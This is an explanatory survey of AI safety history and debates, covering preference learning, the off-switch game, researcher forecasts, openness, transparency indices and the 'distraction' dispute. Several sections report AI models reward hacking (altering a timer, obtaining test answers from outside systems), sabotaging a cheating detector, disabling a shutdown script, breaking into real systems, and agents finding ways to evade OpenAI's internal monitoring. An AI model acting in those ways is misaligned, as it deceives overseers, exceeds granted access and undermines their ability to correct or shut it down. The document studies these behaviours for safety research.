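If people can't write down what they want, they may still recognise it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare short clips of a program's behaviour instead of writing a score for it. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The program acted in a game or simulation and adjusted its behaviour to get more predicted reward.
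2. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices and supplied the predicted reward.

The reward model gives each moment in a clip a number. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

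P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers the first total relative to the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the 73% to 71%.

People made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. The robots did nearly as well as programs trained on the true score, while results on the games were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, although nobody had a good formula for scoring one.

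The reward model is an imperfect measure, so a program can exploit it. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting new comparisons during training, a program playing *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added recordings of expert play in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their method beat simple imitation in seven of nine games, but they also found reward hacking.

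The method later became standard for training chatbots, with written answers in place of video clips. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Research that began partly as a response to long-term risk thus helped turn language models into popular products.

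The method's weakness also appeared in chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' ratings. Users had sometimes rewarded answers that pleased them over answers that would have served them better.

### The off-switch game

Preference learning helps only if people can still correct a system that has learned their preferences wrongly. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley worked out when a machine would have a reason to allow such correction. MIRI researchers had earlier tried to design a machine that would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

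In the earlier example, a robot could act at once, switch itself off or wait for a person to decide, and its action had only two possible values. Suppose the robot instead considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the value will allow the action only when that value is positive. That happens 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

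The incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the next best option:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's value to the person, π(U) is the chance that the person lets it go ahead, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. In the example, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

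However, people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice at random in a share e of cases, waiting is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e. This falls below 10 once e exceeds about 31%, and the robot then does better by acting at once. That is sometimes the right result, as a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a robot could override an adult whose judgement it underrated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot that is too uncertain asks permission so often that it is of little use.

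Ryan Carey, who also analysed the cost of compute, raised a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The argument assumes that the robot's beliefs about what people value are correctly specified. Suppose an action is really worth −20, but a programming error makes the robot certain that it is worth between 10 and 60. If a person tries to stop it, the robot must interpret this as a mistake. As long as it expects people to make some mistakes, it gains by disabling the switch.

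Carey's objection is serious because people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake in the design. He argued that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on something much smaller, such as one component that engineers have checked. The theorem is also hard to apply to language models, since it concerns a machine that calculates with explicit probabilities about what people want, and ordinary training doesn't produce such a machine.

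### What AI researchers expected

The urgency of this research depended on when very capable AI might arrive. According to Futurism's *What is AI?*, most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico meeting guessed that human-level AI would come before 2060, but they were not a random sample of AI researchers.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had conducted a broader survey in 2012 and 2013. They approached people at two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI researchers, and asked when machines would "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed everyone who had published at the two main machine learning conferences in 2015. They asked about a more demanding standard, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's group repeated the survey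 in 2023 with authors from six leading venues.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

Low response rates can cause bias, since people with strong views may be more eager to reply. A more obvious problem with Müller and Bostrom's sample is that 72 of their 170 replies came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were presumably more likely than most researchers to think it achievable.

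The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2061 for tasks and by 2138 for occupations. These dates should have been about the same, since a machine that can do every task can also do every job. In 2023 the gap was still 69 years. Forecasts were also later when researchers asked for the probability by a given year than when they asked for the year by which a given probability would be reached. Any single date from these surveys is therefore weak evidence.

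Changes between similar surveys are more informative. The 50% date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release.

Events up to December 2026 suggest that researchers overestimated how long AI would take to do some intellectual work and underestimated how long it would take to do some physical work. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to produce mathematical research fit for the top journals in about 2059. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem in analysis since 1991, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The survey question also required AI to come up with the theorems itself, which these results don't show, but the forecast still looks decades too late. The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant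 by about 2022, which was too early.

Neither definition of human-level AI has clearly been met. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The forecasters gave the early dates in the table only a 10% chance, so missing two of those dates does not count against the forecasters.

The surveys also asked about danger. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average probability of 18% to an extremely bad outcome, on the scale of an existential catastrophe, but the most cited researchers gave 8%. The median in both of Grace's surveys was 5% for an outcome as bad as human extinction. These figures show that concern extended beyond a few philosophers. They are much weaker as estimates of the risk, because people who build AI systems have no record of predicting such events.

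### Cheating and shutdown in tests of real models

Researchers can now test some of the early predictions on systems that people use. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, it had to make a program faster and instead altered the timer. The rate depends greatly on the task, as METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 attempts on a larger set of mostly simpler software tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so a failure to understand the user's wishes doesn't explain the cheating.

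Cheating can also spread to other behaviour and to other models. In November 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. Asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had given the model information about possible cheats beforehand, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that models copy each other's cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

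The evidence on shutdown is harder to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that a script would soon switch off the machine. Even when explicitly told to allow this, o3 disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs. This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which resists shutdown so that it can keep playing, but conflicting instructions may explain the result better than a drive to keep running. Two researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

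More serious incidents followed in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it did find their behaviour misaligned.

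In the incident OpenAI disclosed in July, its models left a test environment and obtained the answers to their test from Hugging Face's systems. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* calls this one of the most egregious examples of reward hacking outside the laboratory. It is also a small example of instrumental convergence, because the models gained unauthorized access to get a higher score.

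### How far this supports the extinction argument

These results support two parts of the early argument. Capable systems sometimes pursue a measure at the expense of what people wanted, and they sometimes gain access or get round controls because it helps with a task. In 2016 the clearest example was a video-game boat going in circles, but ten years later the same kind of fault had affected companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

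To cause human extinction, a system would also have to keep pursuing a harmful goal across many situations and gain enough power that people could not stop it. In the published incidents, the models were trying to complete a particular test, and people discovered and investigated what the models had done. No experiment has shown a model with a lasting goal of its own that could defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

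The absence of a catastrophe does not refute the argument either. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes over the solar system in order to settle the Riemann hypothesis. AI has now helped to settle it without doing so, which shows that superhuman results in mathematics don't require a machine that seizes resources. But Bostrom's system was far more powerful than today's models, and good behaviour by a system that could not take control is limited evidence about one that could.

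The most capable models are not public. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. These employees know more about the models than outsiders do, but some thought the problems could be fixed while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some staff have also discussed keeping future models internal, but Anthropic said this would not make a model safe.

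## Where the three concerns conflict

A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself makes the model harder for criminals to misuse, but it also reserves the model's abilities for its owners and stops outsiders from studying how the model works. Someone who worries mainly about long-term risk may therefore welcome secrecy that someone worried about opacity or concentration would oppose. Critics have also argued since at least 2016 that talk of machines escaping control draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

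### Bostrom on openness

When Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he said the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about this, partly because many of them also feared concentrated power.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. He used "openness" mostly to mean publishing code, algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable.

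Bostrom thought the near-term effects of openness were mostly good, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. His main long-term worry was a closer race, since the leader's advantage shrinks if every developer has the same algorithms. He imagines a safety method that takes six months to add to a working system. A developer with a nine-month lead could add it and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. More competitors increase the danger, because a single reckless developer can cause a disaster. If each has a 10% chance of skipping the safety work, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

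Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself. But Bostrom pointed out that when algorithms are free, computing power matters more, which could favour those who are already rich. He also thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to performance, because developers get constant feedback on whether a system works but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe.

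His conclusions depend on what a developer shares:

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, if this doesn't reveal too much else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good |
| Current abilities and expected progress | Mixed, since it helps society prepare but may intensify a race |
| Algorithms and code | Good while very advanced AI is far off, but risky when it is close |

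The last row suggests that a developer should start open and become secretive later. But Bostrom saw that a promise to share is not credible if the developer can reverse the policy. OpenAI's founders had already discussed such a reversal. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from it, and Musk agreed.

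Bostrom identifies ways openness could help or harm, but doesn't measure any of them. His case against openness also depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. If the leader would instead use it to sell products or gain power, a closer race would do much less harm.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

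VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular software library for neural networks, was among those who called this a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip company Nvidia, said it would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources but do little to stop malicious groups from copying the work.

EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that a few journalists had tried the full model while academics could not. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed, although OpenAI had only listed possible misuses without seriously assessing how likely they were. EFF also linked secrecy to the concentration of resources, arguing that companies already had commercial reasons to hide data and code, and that a culture of open publication was one of the few pressures on them to share.

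In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang (2019) distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a fake picture, whereas knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. He therefore thought wide access to GPT-2 would make people safer. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce. Zhang's argument is good for a single convincing fake but weaker for large volumes of text, because knowing that spam exists doesn't make the real messages easier to find.

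In May 2019 OpenAI began releasing larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million parameters that month, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Four outside research groups studied the model in the meantime. One group, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found its writing. The three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the last increase in size added little. Another group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

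OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. If 1% of the posts on a website came from GPT-2 and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, only about 16% of the posts it flagged would be from GPT-2.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI had monitored online forums known for disinformation and hate, and had found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building tools to do so. They attributed the discussion to media coverage of the first announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest in misusing the model. They could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who don't plan in public forums.

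Others had copied the model by then. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two recent graduates of Brown University did publish a similar model in August, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

The lack of visible harm, even after the full release, suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI feared. It is weaker evidence about whether staged release works, because there was little harm to prevent. Staged release also can't work if someone leaks the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developers first let people use it online.

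Withholding a model is far more effective now that training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, because very few groups can copy it. Secrecy in turn helps keep resources concentrated in those groups. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers in 2020, and released no language model's parameters from then until August 2025. It left GPT-4's size, hardware and training data out of its 2023 report on the model, citing both competition and safety. When a company gives both reasons, outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

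### Scoring what companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure this secrecy. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each type of information a company disclosed adequately. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
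|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Changes in the average score are hard to interpret. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information themselves, but for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) they asked companies to submit reports. Companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of that year's rise therefore reflected new disclosure, though it was prompted by a questionnaire.

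*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. The 17-point fall therefore doesn't show that the average company became 17 points more secretive.

Other evidence suggests some decline in transparency. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but later stopped.

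A company can also release a model's parameters without being transparent about how it made the model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' parameters but scored only 32 and 26 for transparency, while IBM scored 95. Since every indicator counts equally, a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for describing its training data well enough for others to reproduce it. The score is therefore a better guide to a company's general willingness to disclose information than to whether outsiders can check a particular risk.

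Companies tend to publish the results of safety tests, which is close to what Bostrom recommended. But Wan and colleagues found that they often leave out the details that others would need to repeat the tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also let a few outsiders see what it won't publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

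OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It agreed on a scope of work with each of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This arrangement avoids much of the conflict that Bostrom described, because evaluators can look for danger without giving rivals the algorithms. It does little to reduce concentration, since the companies still choose the evaluators, who depend on an invitation and lack the legal powers of bank examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report on large models, anticipated this problem and proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

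### The charge of distraction

The other dispute is about which dangers deserve attention. In a 2016 *New York Times* article, the researcher Kate Crawford called worry about superintelligence a distraction from problems AI was already causing at work and in the courts. She wrote that the loudest voices in that debate belonged to affluent white men, for whom a superior machine might seem the biggest threat, while people who already faced discrimination had more immediate reasons to worry.

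The strongest form of the charge against focusing on long-term risk is that it diverts limited time and money from people AI already harms to speculative future victims, and that companies benefit from this focus. A warning that AI could end the world makes a company's product sound powerful and doesn't require the company to fix anything it sells today.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements with roots in eugenics. One of these is transhumanism, which seeks to enhance human beings through technology. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both make the race to build AGI seem necessary, while its builders avoid responsibility for present harm. They also argued that engineers can't properly test a system for safety unless someone specifies what it is for, and that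 no one can do this for a system meant to do everything.

The history is a poor guide to whether the danger is real, because a warning can be correct regardless of the politics of the people who first gave it. The argument about testing is better, and someone worried about losing control of AI could readily accept it.

The opposite charge is that people who study present harms ignore much larger stakes. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average.

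That is a good reason not to dismiss the subject, but a funder dividing a budget also needs to know how much a grant would reduce each danger. Researchers can at least measure whether a change to a credit model reduces wrongful refusals, but nobody can yet measure how much a grant lowers the chance of extinction.

### Attempts at reconciliation

AI safety and research on fair machine learning had grown into separate fields. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) describe the first as centred on extinction and long time scales, and the second as centred on inequality and systems already in use. They found little exchange between the two fields.

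Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2018 that the more important division was between researchers who wanted AI to benefit society and those who pursued it for its intellectual interest. Both sides of the dispute belonged to the first group and would gain if more researchers joined it. He suggested emphasising near-term AI in practice, because more people already cared about it.

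In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that the two sets of problems are connected, because research on making systems reliable and understandable helps with both, and early decisions about regulation can shape what is possible later.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because they mix up how capable a system is, how far into the future its effects extend, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. For example, a government could use existing face-recognition software to suppress opposition for decades, which would be a long-term and fairly extreme effect of a present technology.

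These proposals make the division look less natural and identify work that both sides should want. People still have to choose between projects that serve only one side, such as helping claimants appeal against wrongful benefit decisions or studying how a superintelligent system might resist shutdown.

### Attention, money, policy and who is heard

"Distraction" can refer to several different claims, which need different evidence.

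| What long-term risk supposedly takes away | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Attention | People care less about present harm after hearing about extinction |
| Money | Funders move grants from present harm to long-term risk |
| Policy | Governments drop or delay rules on present harm in favour of long-term risk |
| A hearing | Officials and journalists consult people worried about extinction instead of people whom AI already harms |

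Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

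Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The same rating for present harm also rose, by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise could easily be chance. In every group in the June study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

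In one contrary result, from May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few would look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger June study found a rise of 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, so the drop in May was probably due to chance.

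This is good evidence against a simple version of the attention claim, in which a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about present harm. It doesn't show what happens after years of such coverage. The participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a newspaper has room for only a few stories on its front page.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners worried about long-term risk have a practical reason to talk about present harm.

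The experiments don't test the other three claims. The claim about money depends mainly on what donors would otherwise have funded. Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the 2015 grants because they were worried about advanced AI, so it is far from clear that the money would have gone to research on biased algorithms. The grants also covered some research on opacity, which helps with present harm too.

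The evidence on whether fear of extinction has distracted policymakers from everyday uses of AI is mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models, but the EU's AI Act covers both advanced models and everyday uses. The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, well before most of its rules for high-risk uses, which were postponed. Late technical standards partly explain the delay, and there is no good evidence that fear of extinction caused it.

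The claim about who is heard has some support. Before the British summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and civil rights groups, signed a letter complaining that it had left out the people most affected by AI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that equating safety with extinction may also drive away researchers who work on everyday failures. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with problems such as noisy data. Their search left out most of the online forums and unreviewed papers where people discuss extinction, so it probably understates that side of the field. The review shows that much safety research has little to do with extinction, but it doesn't measure how many researchers have been put off by equating the two.

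### Where the concerns support each other

A borrower who has been refused a loan and a researcher looking for a dangerous goal in a network both need to know why a model behaves as it does. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk is a standard example of opacity, but it also did well on its measure while missing what the hospital wanted. Methods that reliably expose such faults would help with both present and future systems.

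Concentrated ownership makes this work harder. Stanford CRFM reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points in the 2025 index for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Even a perfect method for reading a network's parameters would be little use to outsiders who can't get them. If companies start to keep their strongest models for internal use, outsiders won't even be able to test those models' outputs.

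METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) shows what researchers can learn from access to a company's internal systems. Two researchers, from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards and may discover how to cheat. Nobody could have found this out by using ChatGPT. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.
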